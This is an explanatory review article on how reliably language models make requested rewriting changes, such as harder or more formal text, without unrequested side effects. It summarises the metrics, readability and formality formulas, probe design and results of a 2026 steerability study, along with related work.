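# Prompting, best-of-N sampling and reinforcement learning as ways to steer a language model: effects on miscalibration and side effects

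## What is steerability, and what are the three ways to get it?

Steerability is how reliably a language model's output matches a wide range of specific user goals. Rewriting is a convenient task for studying it because the user provides a source text and names the change to make. For example, a user might ask the model to make "My bus didn't come, so I walked home and got soaked" harder to read but no more formal. One good answer would be "My bus never materialised, so I ended up trudging home and getting absolutely saturated." The words are longer and rarer, but it still sounds like someone complaining to a friend.

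Miscalibration is too little or too much of the requested change. "My bus didn't arrive, so I walked home and got drenched" is hardly more difficult than the original, and a version full of meteorological jargon would be far too difficult. A side effect is a change that nobody asked for. "Owing to the cancellation of the scheduled service, the passenger completed the journey on foot in heavy rain" may well have the right level of difficulty, but it is also more formal than the original.

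Both failures can occur in a single answer. *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (Chang, Schnabel and colleagues, 2026), the central study on this subject, illustrates its method with the source text "Cats are animals" and a user who wants it harder to read and a little longer. The ideal answer is "Cats are classified as Felis catus," which has six words. The bad example, which begins "Say, felines are totally like", has thirteen words and a lot of slang. The paper's diagram has axes only for reading level and length, so it doesn't show the slang. This suggests that the number of side effects counted depends on which properties researchers choose to measure.

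Chang and colleagues take the term "side effect" from AI safety. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) imagined a robot rewarded only for moving a box across a room. If a vase of water is in the way, the robot will probably knock it over, because its reward does not depend on the vase. The designer can add a penalty for breaking vases, but a room holds too many breakable things to list. A person who asks for a harder text has a similar problem, since nobody lists every property of the text that should stay the same. The analogy is loose because Amodei and colleagues are concerned with harm, and they point out that a side effect everyone likes need not be avoided. Chang and colleagues' rewriting study counts any unrequested change as an error, even one the user might have liked.

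The study grew out of a shorter paper, *Measuring Steerability in Large Language Models* (Chang, Wiens and colleagues, 2024), written for a NeurIPS workshop on safe generative AI. That paper proposed a quantitative definition of steerability and a test based on rewriting. The same four researchers posted the full study as a preprint in May 2025, and the AAAI conference published it in March 2026 in a special track on AI alignment. By then they worked at the University of Michigan, Microsoft Research and Netflix. The full study separates miscalibration from side effects and compares three ways of reducing them: prompt engineering, best-of-N sampling and fine-tuning with reinforcement learning (RL). It uses models from 2024 and early 2025, which are several generations behind those of late 2026.

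Other researchers use "steerability" for related ideas. *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable* (Vafa, Bentley and colleagues, 2025) separates what a model can produce from what a user with a goal can get out of it, and uses the word only for the second. *Evaluating the Prompt Steerability of Large Language Models* (Miehling et al., 2024) examines how far prompts can shift a model's persona from its baseline behaviour. That is closer to a measure of range than of accuracy, because a model that can shift a long way may still miss the behaviour the user asked for.

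Unless stated otherwise, "miscalibration" here means changing a text by the wrong amount. In machine learning, "calibration" usually means that a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. A model could be perfectly calibrated in that sense and still make a text far too formal when asked to make it "slightly more formal". Some miscalibration may come from wording. Chang and colleagues use "slightly" to request small changes and "much" to request large ones, and they expect some error to remain because a model may interpret "slightly" as a different size of change than they intended.

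### A distribution over answers

A language model does not hold one fixed answer to each request. Given a stretch of text, it computes a probability for every token (a word or a piece of a word) that could come next. A program picks a token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats until the answer ends. The probability of a whole answer *y* to a prompt *x* is the product of the steps:

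P(*y* | *x*) = P(*y*₁ | *x*) × P(*y*₂ | *x*, *y*₁) × P(*y*₃ | *x*, *y*₁, *y*₂) × …

Together, these products form a probability distribution over all possible answers, so two runs of the bus request can give different rewrites, one chatty and one stiff. The program can instead take the most likely token at every step, as Chang and colleagues do by default, and then a given prompt always leads to the same answer. In either case, steering aims to make it more likely that the user receives an answer with the requested change, in the requested amount, and no other changes.

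*AI Steerability 360* (Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2026), a paper on an IBM software toolkit, sorts steering methods by whether they act on the input, the model's weights, its internal activations while it runs, or the output. Prompt engineering acts on the input, RL fine-tuning acts on the weights, and best-of-N sampling fits most naturally under output. The comparison leaves out methods that act on activations, typically by adding a vector to the model's internal state; Chang and colleagues wanted methods that suit requests to change several properties by different amounts.

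### What each method does to the distribution

Prompt engineering changes *x* and leaves the model as it is. *The Prompt Report* (Schulhoff, Ilie and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, describes it as a loop of running the prompt on some data, evaluating the outputs and revising the wording. For the bus sentence, the user might suggest specific edits, such as swapping short words for longer ones, ask the model to list its planned edits before making them, or add a negative prompt, an instruction to change nothing else. Each wording gives a different, sometimes very different, distribution P(*y* | *x*), but the same weights define all of them. Schulhoff and colleagues therefore warn against reading too much into the common phrase that models "learn" from a prompt, since the prompt may only be specifying a task that the training data already covered.

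Best-of-N sampling, as defined by Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, draws *n* independent answers from a reference model, scores each with a reward function, and returns the one with the highest score. In the rewriting study, the score is steering error, the distance between the result the user asked for and the result the model delivered, so the answer with the lowest score is returned. Best-of-N sampling changes neither the prompt nor the model's weights, but the user is in effect sampling from a new distribution that favours better-scoring answers.

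Best-of-N can work with only a few draws when good answers are common. In a toy case from Beirami and colleagues, a model has two equally likely outputs, one good and one bad. Best-of-N returns the bad one only if every draw is bad, which has probability 1/2ᴺ, or one in sixteen for four draws. Rare good answers take many more draws to find. If one draw in a hundred is good, the chance of at least one good answer is 1 − 0.99ᴺ, which is about 4% for four draws and about 72% for 128, the largest number that Chang and colleagues try. Best-of-N cannot help if the model never produces a good answer.

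RL fine-tuning changes the model's weights, and therefore its distribution over answers. The training program samples answers from the model, scores them, and adjusts the weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. It then samples again from the adjusted model. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) contrasts RL, which works on the response as a whole, with instruction fine-tuning, which trains a model to predict the next token of example texts. RL requires a way to tell better versions of the bus sentence from worse ones, but nobody has to write the ideal version. In RL from human feedback, the scores usually come from a second model trained on people's preferences. Chang and colleagues don't need a second model because they compute steering error with a formula and use its negative as the reward.

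Unchecked, training of this kind can pull a model a long way from where it started, and many versions include a brake. Beirami and colleagues write the common objective as

maximise E[*r*(*x*, *y*)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here *r* is the reward, π is the model in training and π_ref is the starting model, meaning the instruction-tuned model before this round of RL. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another, and β sets how strongly that movement is penalized. In the exact solution, each answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability multiplied by e^(*r*/β). If two answers start out equally likely and their rewards differ by 1, the odds in favor of the higher-reward answer become about 7.4 to 1 when β is 0.5, and about 2.7 to 1 when β is 1. Real training only approximates this formula. All requests also share the same weights, so training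 on one kind of request can help or hurt the answers to another.

| Method | What changes | What it needs | When the cost falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt engineering | The text that the model conditions on | Words only | While the user tries out wordings |
| Best-of-N sampling | Which of N answers the user receives | A score and N draws | On every request |
| RL fine-tuning | The weights, and so the distribution | A score, training data and access to the weights | Mostly once, before use |

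Access to the model determines which method many people can use. Anyone with a chat window can reword a prompt, but RL fine-tuning requires control over the weights. Chang and colleagues test OpenAI's models through the company's interface, but for RL they use Llama 3.1 8B, a small model whose weights Meta publishes. Lambert writes that RL from human feedback also takes far more compute, data and time than simple instruction fine-tuning, and that it works well only from a strong starting point.

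Reinforcement learning needs a way to score outputs, and so does best-of-N sampling unless the user picks the draft by hand. Formulas exist for reading difficulty and length, and rough ones exist for formality. None exists for "make it sound more like me", so a user who wants that can only reword the prompt or read N drafts and pick one. The methods can also be combined. For example, a better prompt improves the drafts that best-of-N sampling produces. Miehling and colleagues built their toolkit partly so that researchers could test such combinations.

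### Why pass-or-fail scores miss both failures

Many tests of instruction following would give the chatty bus sentence and the insurance-claim version the same mark. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best-known example, IFEval, which has 25 types of instruction and 541 prompts. A short program can check whether a response follows each instruction, such as "write in more than 400 words". Zhou and colleagues used only instructions of this kind because human ratings are slow and hard to reproduce, a model that acts as judge can be wrong, and nobody can settle objectively whether an answer has "a funny tone".

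Pass/fail checks are clear, but they don't measure how far an answer is from the requested amount. With a minimum of 400 words, answers of 401 and 4,000 words both pass, while answers of 399 and 40 words both fail. Some IFEval instructions set a range instead, such as 450 to 500 words. A range rules out answers that are far too long, but it still scores a miss of five words the same as a miss of 500.

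IFEval lacks a baseline for measuring side effects. Its prompts typically ask for a new text, such as an email or an essay, so there is no source text whose formality could be compared with the answer's. Running the same checks on rewrites would not be enough, because each check covers only its own instruction. For example, a program that counts words will pass a longer text even if the tone has also changed.

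Some newer evaluations do score side effects separately, though their definition can be broader. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (October 2026), an evaluation suite, defines a side effect as the drop in a model's score on some other measure when a steering method is applied. Its measures cover language quality, general abilities, and safety and reliability. One of them, IFEval, would detect a method that made a model worse at following instructions in general. A rewrite that came out too formal might go undetected, because fluent formal prose can score well on all of these measures.

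Chang and colleagues also object that benchmarks built from chat logs or web text contain mostly common requests. People often ask for a text to be "more formal and longer" but rarely for it to be "more formal but shorter", so a model could fail nearly every request of the rare type with little effect on its average score. Their own test set, called a steerability probe, therefore spreads source texts and requests evenly over the possible combinations of properties.

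## How are miscalibration and side effects measured?

To measure miscalibration and side effects, Chang and colleagues represent each text as a point in a goal-space, which has an axis from 0 to 1 for each property they measure. With only two properties, such as reading difficulty and formality, goal-space is a square. A chatty message in short words would be near the bottom left corner and a contract near the top right.

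Each rewrite involves three points. The source point, *s*, represents the text the user supplies. The requested point, *t*, represents the text the user wants, and any property the request doesn't mention keeps its value from *s*. The reached point, *o*, represents the model's output.

### Splitting the error in two

Steering error is the straight-line distance between the requested point and the reached point:

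steering error = ‖*o* − *t*‖

A perfect rewrite has a steering error of 0. A bad score doesn't reveal which of the two failures is to blame, so Chang and colleagues draw a line from *s* through *t* and split the error into a part along that line and a part at right angles to it:

miscalibration = (error along the line) / ‖*t* − *s*‖

orthogonality = (error at right angles to the line) / ‖*o* − *s*‖

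The first denominator is the size of the change the user requested, and the second is the size of the change the model made.

Suppose a user wants a text to be harder to read but no more or less formal. With difficulty as the first coordinate and formality as the second, the source is at (0.3, 0.4), the request is (0.7, 0.4), and the output is at (0.9, 0.7). The output misses the request by 0.2 in difficulty and 0.3 in formality, so steering error is √(0.2² + 0.3²), or about 0.36. The user asked for a change of 0.4 in difficulty and the model overshot by 0.2, so miscalibration is 0.2/0.4 = 0.5. The text moved a total distance of √(0.6² + 0.3²) ≈ 0.67, with a component of 0.3 at right angles to the requested change, so orthogonality is 0.3/0.67 ≈ 0.45.

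Miscalibration has no sign. An output that stopped halfway, at a difficulty of 0.5, would also have scored 0.5.

Orthogonality is the sine of the angle between the requested movement and the actual one. The source, the output and the nearest point on the line form a right-angled triangle. Its longest side is the actual movement, ‖*o* − *s*‖, and the side opposite the angle at *s* is the error at right angles to the request. Orthogonality is the second length divided by the first. In the example, the angle is about 27 degrees. The score depends only on the direction of movement, so small and large movements at the same angle score the same.

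Here are four possible outputs for the same request, including one that moves the wrong way:

| Output | Steering error | Miscalibration | Orthogonality |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.7), too hard and too formal | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| (0.4, 0.5), slightly harder, slightly more formal | 0.32 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| (0.3, 0.4), unchanged | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0 |
| (0.1, 0.4), easier instead of harder | 0.60 | 1.50 | 0 |

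The first two rows show an awkward consequence of the different denominators. Going from the timid output to the bold one, miscalibration falls from 0.75 to 0.50 and orthogonality from 0.71 to 0.45, yet steering error rises from 0.32 to 0.36. To recover the total error, one has to undo both divisions:

(steering error)² = (miscalibration × requested distance)² + (orthogonality × distance moved)²

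A smaller share of the bold output's movement is sideways, but it moves almost five times as far, so its sideways error is larger in absolute terms. Chang and colleagues warn of this effect in their results, where both parts may improve from one model to the next while median steering error stays the same. They chose the denominators so that the same error counts more when the request is small.

The scores are harder to interpret when a request changes several properties at once. Say a user wants a text 0.3 harder and 0.3 more formal, and the model makes it 0.5 harder and 0.1 more formal. Measured along the requested direction, the text moved the right distance, so miscalibration is 0, although the text is now too hard and not formal enough. Orthogonality is 0.55 because the two changes are in the wrong proportion, even though no unrequested property has changed. Chang and colleagues' main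 test changes three of four properties per request, so high orthogonality can reflect a change in the fourth property, a wrong mix of the other three, or both. Orthogonality isolates side effects only when a request changes one property, as in the smaller test they use for RL.

The number of axes also affects orthogonality. With two axes, movement in a random direction has an average orthogonality of 0.64. With four, the average is 0.85, because there are more ways to move off target. An orthogonality of 0.5 is therefore a better result in the four-property test than in the two-property one.

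### Four properties and their formulas

Chang and colleagues use four properties that a program can compute by rule: reading difficulty, formality, lexical diversity and length. The rules are transparent and take little compute, which matters when a model must be scored thousands of times, but two of them only roughly match what a reader would mean by the property's name.

Reading difficulty is the Flesch-Kincaid grade, which Kincaid, Fishburne and colleagues (1975), in *Derivation of New Readability Formulas*, worked out for enlisted personnel in the US Navy. It estimates the American school grade needed to read a text:

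grade = 0.39 × (words / sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables / words) − 15.59

Longer sentences and longer words raise the Flesch–Kincaid grade, regardless of meaning. By a hand count, "My bus didn't come, so I walked home and got soaked" scores 1.6. The insurance-claim version, with its "cancellation of the scheduled service", scores 11.1. The chatty version scores 13.5 because "materialised", "absolutely" and "saturated" have thirteen syllables between them, though few readers would find it harder than the insurance-claim version. Such distortions tend to even out over a few hundred words, but not completely. Wikipedia's *Flesch–Kincaid readability tests* adds that these formulas neglect differences between readers and the effects of content and layout.

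The formality score comes from the linguistic work of Francis Heylighen and Jean-Marc Dewaele. Heylighen and Dewaele (2002), in *Variation in the contextuality of language*, start from the idea that some language depends heavily on its context. "She left it there yesterday" means little to someone who wasn't present, whereas "The plumber left the ladder in the garage on Monday" mostly explains itself. Pronouns and verbs are typical of the first style, nouns and articles of the second. With each word class as a percentage of the words in the text, the score is

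F = (nouns + adjectives + prepositions + articles − pronouns − verbs − adverbs − interjections + 100) / 2

According to *Measuring formality through word frequencies*, an online summary of the method, the results generally agree quite well with intuition about which kinds of text are formal. (Chang and colleagues' appendix swaps the labels, calling the nouns context-dependent and the pronouns context-independent, but the arithmetic is the same.)

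The formula counts only word classes, so it misses much of what people mean by tone. Replacing "kids" with "children" or "get" with "obtain" doesn't change the score, because the word class stays the same. A model can lower the score by adding adverbs, without using any slang, and raise it by turning verbs into nouns.

Heylighen and Dewaele warn that a sample probably needs a few hundred words for its formality score to be even minimally reliable, and that scores for single sentences serve only as illustrations (quoted in the documentation for *formality*, a software function that computes the score). Chang and colleagues accept texts of 50 words or more, and some of their requests for a shorter text set targets as low as 78 words. Formality scores for the shortest rewrites are therefore probably noisy, and some of that noise will look like a side effect.

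Lexical diversity measures how long a text runs before it repeats too many words. A program reads the text in chunks, tracking the number of different words in the current chunk divided by the total number of words in it. When that ratio drops below a threshold, generally 0.72, the program ends the chunk and starts a new one. For example, "The cat sat on the mat and the dog sat" has seven different words out of ten, a ratio of 0.70, so the chunk ends there. The score is the average length of the chunks. It is valid only for texts of at least 50 words, so Chang and colleagues set that as their minimum.

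Length is a plain word count.

These four numbers have very different sizes, so Chang and colleagues rescale each one using a large collection of seed texts. They cut off the lowest and highest 2.5% of values, set the ends of the remaining range to 0 and 1, and place everything else in proportion:

| Property | Value at 0 | Value at 1 | A step of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading difficulty (school grade) | 2.8 | 12.9 | 1.0 grade |
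| Formality (F score) | 40.4 | 69.1 | 2.9 points |
| Lexical diversity (average chunk, in words) | 44.8 | 128.5 | 8.4 words |
| Length (words) | 78 | 1,509 | 143 words |

On these scales, the worked example started with a text at about grade 6. The user wanted grade 10 and received grade 12.

Values beyond either end of the scale count as 0 or 1, so a rewrite at grade 13 gets the same difficulty score as one at grade 18. This makes the worst overshoots look smaller than they are.

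The length scale is also odd because it measures absolute numbers of words, while people tend to judge length proportionally. If a model doubles the length of a 200-word post, most users would say the post is much longer, but it moves by only 0.14 on this scale.

### Building the probe

The steerability probe begins with 8,303 seed texts of 50 to 2,048 words each, drawn from four public collections: 2,996 news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, 2,903 passages from books on Project Gutenberg, 2,116 Reddit posts about embarrassing personal experiences, and 288 recaps of television episodes. Many of the Reddit posts lacked punctuation, which would have inflated the reading grade because a missing full stop makes two sentences look like one long one. Chang and colleagues therefore made sure that every paragraph ended with a full stop.

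Ordinary texts cluster in some parts of goal-space and leave others nearly empty. To spread the sources more evenly, Chang and colleagues train a simple classifier to tell the points of real seed texts from points scattered at random. If the classifier gives a text a probability *P* of being real, the text's sampling weight is (1 − *P*)/*P*. A common type with *P* = 0.8 gets a weight of 0.25, and a rare one with *P* = 0.2 gets 4.

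They then draw 64 source texts and write 32 requests for each, which makes 2,048 prompts. For each request, a program picks three of the four properties at random and moves each up or down by 0.1 to 0.7, keeping it within the scale. The fourth property should stay the same. If the sources are evenly spread, the requested point is about two-thirds of a unit from the source on average. A model that returned every text unchanged would have a steering error of about that size, which is a useful baseline for real models' scores.

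Every requested change stays on the scale, so each is possible on its own. For instance, a very informal text never comes with a request to make it more informal. Chang and colleagues assume that combinations of changes are also possible, but their procedure doesn't check this. Even a careful human editor might be unable to produce some mixtures of length, diversity, difficulty and formality, and the study has no human rewrites for comparison.

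A template turns the numerical targets into a sentence such as "make it longer, use less diverse language, and more formal", with the properties in random order, so the model is never given the numbers themselves. Changes smaller than 0.2 get the word "slightly", changes larger than 0.5 get "much", and those in between get neither. It would be unfair to penalize a model for missing a target of exactly 0.37 when its prompt only included "more formal", so Chang and colleagues sort both the requested and the actual changes into the same bins before they report scores. For example, a change of 0.45 matches a request for 0.3.

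The bins remove one kind of unfairness, but the measurement is still unfair in another way, because the prompt doesn't tell the model that "longer" without a modifier means roughly 290 to 715 extra words, whatever the length of the source. If the request were simply to make the text longer, doubling the 200-word post would count as miscalibration because the result would be only "slightly" longer, though a user might well be satisfied with it.

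Chang and colleagues also tested whether spreading the source texts evenly affects the results. They built a second probe without the weights, and the scores were similar but very slightly worse. This suggests that the main results don't depend on a few unusual sources. It is weaker evidence about unusual requests, since the weights apply to the source texts and not to the changes.

The RL experiments use a smaller probe that covers only reading difficulty and formality, and each request usually changes one of the two. The training set has 3,072 requests based on 384 sources. The test set has 16 requests for each of another 64 sources that the model did not see in training.

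### Checking the measures

Chang and colleagues tested whether the formulas agree with a reader's judgment, using Llama 3.1 8B in place of human readers. They showed the model each source text and its rewrite in random order and asked which was harder to read, more diverse in its language, more verbose and more formal. The model's answers matched the formulas on 84% of pairs for length, 73% for both difficulty and formality, and 67% for diversity, compared with about 50% for guessing. Chang and colleagues derived the agreement figures from a rank correlation.

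The judge agreed with the length formula 84% of the time. Word count is objective, so most of the disagreement must come from the judge or from the difference between "longer" and "more verbose". A judge this unreliable would also disagree fairly often with a perfect formula for formality. The agreement shows that the formulas track something real, but not how closely. The same model wrote the rewrites and judged them, so both may reflect the same blind spots about what makes a text formal. The test also covers only the direction of a change. It provides no evidence that people perceive a step of 0.3 as moderate, which miscalibration depends on.

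Another check guards against cheating, since a model asked for a much harder text could ignore the source and print an unrelated passage with the right scores. Chang and colleagues asked a judge model whether the two texts could be versions of the same text or describe the same event. They then reviewed every "no" themselves, along with 16 randomly chosen "yes" answers. This also catches refusals, truncated answers and replies saying that no text was supplied. The study's public code, MLD3's *Measuring the steerability of large language models*, still includes a manual review of flagged rewrites by default.

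At least 98.8% of rewrites passed in each of the 19 model set-ups, with OpenAI's o3-mini the lowest. The judge was sometimes too strict. It flagged 41 rewrites by GPT-3.5 Turbo, and the human reviewers overruled it on 40 of them. These models evidently don't get their scores by replacing the original text with an unrelated one. But the filter is deliberately loose. It requires only that both texts "very broadly discuss the same topics", so a rewrite can pass even if it drops or invents a fact.

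No filter removes texts that the model copied unchanged. Orthogonality, the measure of side effects, is undefined for a copy because the distance moved is 0 and the formula divides 0 by 0. Chang and colleagues give copies the best possible score and note that copying is a trivial way to get it. The starting model in their RL experiment copied the text on about one request in eight.

One of their examples shows how orthogonality can mislead when used alone. The model was asked to make a Daily Mail story much more informal. The story was about Natalia Kills, a singer who lost her place as a judge on New Zealand's *X Factor*. The starting model returned it unchanged, so its steering error was 0.564, the full size of the requested change, and its orthogonality was 0. After RL, the model wrote a gossipy version in which the singer is "totally getting roasted". Formality fell almost exactly as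 far as requested, and steering error dropped to 0.267. But orthogonality, calculated from the published coordinates, rose to about 0.43, so that score alone would rank the unchanged story above the rewrite, even though the rewrite came much closer to the request.

Even the side effect in the second version is open to dispute. The reading grade rose from 9.9 to 12.6, the level of the end of high school, although the text is slangy gossip. Shorter words lowered the grade by 1.2, but fillers such as "like" and "you know" lengthened the average sentence from 23 words to 33, which added 3.9 grades. Run-on sentences are tiring to read, so the higher grade has some basis. But the study didn't collect readers' judgments of whether the new version was harder than the original.

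## Why does changing one property of a text change others?

Chang and colleagues first ran the four-property probe without any of the remedies being compared. Every prompt asked for three changes and then told the model that it "MUST not change anything else", so even the baseline used a negative prompt.

Llama 3.3 70B, one of the largest models tested, had a median steering error of 0.452. That is roughly a third lower than the error of about 0.67 from returning every text unchanged. Picking a random level for each property would give an error of 0.770. GPT-4.1 had the lowest median of any model, at 0.429.

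Llama 3.3 70B had the best (lowest) median orthogonality, but it was still 0.718, which corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees. The typical rewrite therefore moved slightly further sideways than towards the request. With four axes, movement in a random direction would have a median of about 0.91. Some of the sideways movement comes from making the requested changes in the wrong proportions, rather than from changing other properties.

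These scores are for models from spring 2025 or earlier, so they are weak evidence about the best models of late 2026. Nobody appears to have published results from testing a 2026 model with the probe. The newest models MLD3 lists as tried with the code are from the generation of Qwen3 and Gemma 3.

The closest newer study, *Explain Like I'm 5 or Whatever I Choose* (2026), tests whether three models from 2025 (GPT-5.1, GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5) can make an answer more or less complex in steps. On 459 research questions, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed the length in the right direction more than 99% of the time at every step. On another measure of complexity, GPT-5.1 moved in the right direction 93% of the time at one step but only 25% at another. These percentages don't measure side effects, but they suggest that some properties were still much harder to control than length.

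### What larger models improved

Larger models were better at judging amounts. Median miscalibration was 0.667 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.455 for Llama 3.1 70B, which has almost nine times as many parameters. Orthogonality fell only slightly with size, and steering error hardly improved. Chang and colleagues found a similar pattern in the GPT, DeepSeek and Qwen3 families, where newer and larger models had lower miscalibration but similar orthogonality.

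Because the denominators differ, miscalibration can fall a long way while steering error barely changes. Suppose a user requests a change of 0.67, and two models both move the text at 46 degrees to the requested direction and stop short. The first covers a third of the requested distance and drifts 0.23 sideways, for a steering error of 0.50. The second covers a little over half the distance but drifts 0.38 sideways, which offsets nearly all of the gain in calibration and leaves a steering error of 0.48.

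Ambiguous wording may explain some of the remaining miscalibration, but it can't explain the side effects, because "Don't change anything else" is an absolute instruction. It is still hard to follow if the model can't tell which of its edits will change other properties of the text.

### Harder usually means more formal

To study side effects more directly, Chang and colleagues looked at prompts that asked Llama 3.3 70B to change a text's reading difficulty but not its formality. They plotted the rewrites with difficulty on the horizontal axis and formality on the vertical axis. The plot shows what they call a "current" from the informal, easy corner towards the formal, hard one. If the model had followed the instructions, the texts would have moved only left or right.

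The plot is an imperfect test. Each prompt in the main probe requested three changes, so the prompts that left out formality also requested changes in length and lexical diversity. The direction of those changes was random, so their effects should mostly cancel out. Very informal texts also start at the bottom of the formality scale, so their measured formality can only rise.

A comparison of correlated and anti-correlated requests supports the same conclusion. Correlated requests ask for changes that usually occur together, such as making a text harder to read and more formal, while anti-correlated requests go against that pattern, such as making it harder to read but less formal. Llama 3.3 70B had a median steering error of 0.404 on correlated requests and 0.535 on anti-correlated ones. The largest GPT, DeepSeek and Qwen3 models in the study also did worse on anti-correlated requests.

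This gap helps to separate two possible causes of the drift. A model might have a constant pull towards hard, formal prose, whatever the user wants. Or it might couple the two properties, so that making a text harder also makes it more formal and making it easier also makes it less formal. A constant pull could produce the current in the plot, but it would help with "harder and more formal" about as much as it hurt with "easier and less formal". Both are correlated requests, so correlated requests would have little or no advantage on average.

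The gap of 0.131 is therefore better evidence for coupling. It could also mean that anti-correlated requests are harder for anyone to satisfy, and without human rewrites the study can't rule that out.

In one of the paper's examples, Llama 3.1 8B was asked to make a Reddit post more formal and easier to read. The post begins "well this happened last night past midnight", and the model's version begins "The aforementioned incident transpired last night". Pronouns fell from 20.9% of the words to 8.7% and nouns rose from 8.8% to 22.0%, so the formality score rose from 41.2 to 64.0. But the average word grew from 1.1 syllables to 1.7, which alone adds about seven school grades, and the reading grade rose from 6.0 to 13.2. Chang and colleagues picked this example because RL later improved it more than any other, so it is an extreme case.

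### The formulas allow combinations that prose resists

Nothing in the formulas forces difficulty and formality to move together. The difficulty formula counts syllables and sentence lengths, while the formality formula counts word classes. By a hand count, four versions of the bus sentence come close to the four corners of the square:

| Version | Reading grade | Formality score |
|---|---|---|
| My bus didn't come, so I walked home and got soaked | 1.6 | 18 |
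| The lack of a bus led to a walk home in the rain | 1.3 | 85 |
| My bus never materialised, so I ended up trudging home and getting absolutely saturated | 13.5 | 14 |
| Owing to the cancellation of the scheduled service, the passenger completed the journey on foot in heavy rain | 11.1 | 89 |

Scores for single sentences are only illustrative, but the second row shows how a writer can raise formality without raising difficulty. Nearly all of its words are nouns, articles and prepositions, and every word has one syllable. However, few people would write "the lack of a bus led to a walk home", and this version no longer mentions the speaker or the soaking.

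The usual ways of making English more formal tend to affect both scores. One of the most common is nominalization, turning a verb or adjective into a noun. Changing "They cancelled the bus" to "the cancellation of the bus" removes a pronoun and a verb and adds a noun, an article and a preposition. It also replaces a two-syllable word with a four-syllable one. Raising the average number of syllables per word by 0.1 adds 1.2 grades, more than a tenth of the probe's difficulty scale. A writer can compensate with shorter sentences, but that takes a second, deliberate edit.

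Sometimes the subject matter links two properties of a text. *From Structured Records to Patient Narratives* (2026) tested ways of keeping model-written health summaries faithful to patients' records. When the system also retrieved reference material for the model, the number of medical terms nearly doubled. Sentence length stayed about the same, but the reading grade rose modestly. Replacing the medical terms with shorter words might have lowered the grade but made the summaries somewhat less precise.

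### Learned from people or added by training?

Models may learn from human writing to change several properties of a text together. Linguists call the kind of language that suits a situation, such as a conversation or a news report, a "register". *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* (Nieth, Gracheva et al., 2026) builds on the work of the linguist Douglas Biber, who studied 67 features of English across 23 registers in 1988. He found that the features cluster into six broad dimensions, because a situation tends to require several of them at once. A scientist writing for strangers, for instance, needs specific nouns and long technical terms. A model that learns to predict such writing will probably learn that these features go together, so a request for harder text may bring in the rest of the academic style.

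The other explanation is that later training adds its own habits. The strongest evidence comes from Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs write like humans?* They compared base versions of Llama 3, which only continue a text, with instruction-tuned versions, which are further trained to follow requests. They gave each model about 500 words of human writing or speech, had it produce 500 more in the same style, and compared the result with how the original continued.

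The base models used most grammatical features at close to human rates. The instruction-tuned versions, along with GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini, used nominalizations about 1.5 to 2 times as often as people did, and they wrote in this dense, noun-heavy style even when the sample was informal. Since the base and tuned versions of Llama share their initial training, the tuning probably caused the difference. Larger models wrote in much the same style as smaller ones, which may help explain why size improved orthogonality so little.

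Nieth and colleagues tested seven instruction-tuned models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B from the rewriting study. They described a situation to each model, such as a conversation or a news story, and compared its text with human examples. Across Biber's 67 features taken together, all seven models wrote differently from people in every register. Which model came closest to human writing depended on the register, not only on size.

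Models can also make prose denser and less personal when they edit someone else's work. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, compared student and model revisions of 86 essays that students wrote about self-driving cars in 2021. Each student had revised their essay after feedback from an expert, and the researchers gave the original essays and the same feedback to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku. The students' revisions typically changed the share of any word class by less than 5%. Even when asked for minimal edits, the models cut pronouns by 31–56% and increased adjectives by 40–87%.

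Unlike Chang and colleagues' study, this comparison has a human baseline, and it includes somewhat newer models. It suggests that revising a text doesn't have to cause the drift. The effect on the probe's formality score is less certain. Fewer pronouns and more adjectives would raise the score, but in general revisions the models also used 25–50% fewer determiners, a class that includes articles, and fewer articles would lower it.

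Lexical diversity is harder to fit into this pattern. *Human vs. LLM Creativity* measured it with the same formula as the probe. In one group of creative texts, the models' writing averaged 191, far above the probe's maximum of 128.5, while people's averaged 97. The models' writing was also harder to read. *More Aligned, Less Diverse?* found that newer, instruction-tuned models wrote news with less lexical diversity than older, untuned ones. The two studies may not conflict, since they differ in task, measure and comparison group, but they give little reason to expect the same drift in every kind of writing.

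Most of this evidence about training shows a constant pull towards dense, formal prose in tuned models, which would help to explain the current in Chang and colleagues' plot. It doesn't show a coupling, in which making a text easier also makes it less formal. Correlations in human writing explain that more naturally. Both explanations are probably partly right.

### What the regression can separate

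Chang and colleagues tried to find out whether the entanglement comes from the source texts or from the model. They used all the rewrites from their best-of-128 experiment with Llama 3.1 8B, about 262,000 in total, and fitted a mixed-effects regression for each pair of properties. In outline, the regression is

output level = effect of the source's level + effect of the requested changes + baseline for that source text + residual

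The residual is whatever the other terms don't predict. If a rewrite is harder and more formal than predicted, both of its residuals are positive. When this happens often, the residuals for difficulty and formality are positively correlated.

Several pairs of properties were positively correlated in the source texts, but many of those correlations became negative in the residuals. Chang and colleagues conclude that the model seems to cause some of the entanglement, though they call the analysis preliminary.

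The regression is evidence against the simplest alternative, that the model only passes on correlations in its input texts. But it can't show where the model's behaviour came from, because a link that Llama learned from human writing during pretraining and one it learned during instruction tuning would both appear as effects of the model. Separating them would require running the same analysis on a base model and its tuned version, as Reinhart and colleagues did for style.

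The two correlations can have opposite signs because they measure different things. The first compares different texts, and the second compares rewrites after adjusting for differences between their sources. Suppose that longer source texts tend to have a more varied vocabulary, but the model lengthens a text by repeating words. Length and diversity would then be positively correlated across the sources and negatively correlated across the rewrites. This would reflect how the model lengthens texts, and wouldn't mean that it had reversed something it learned from people.

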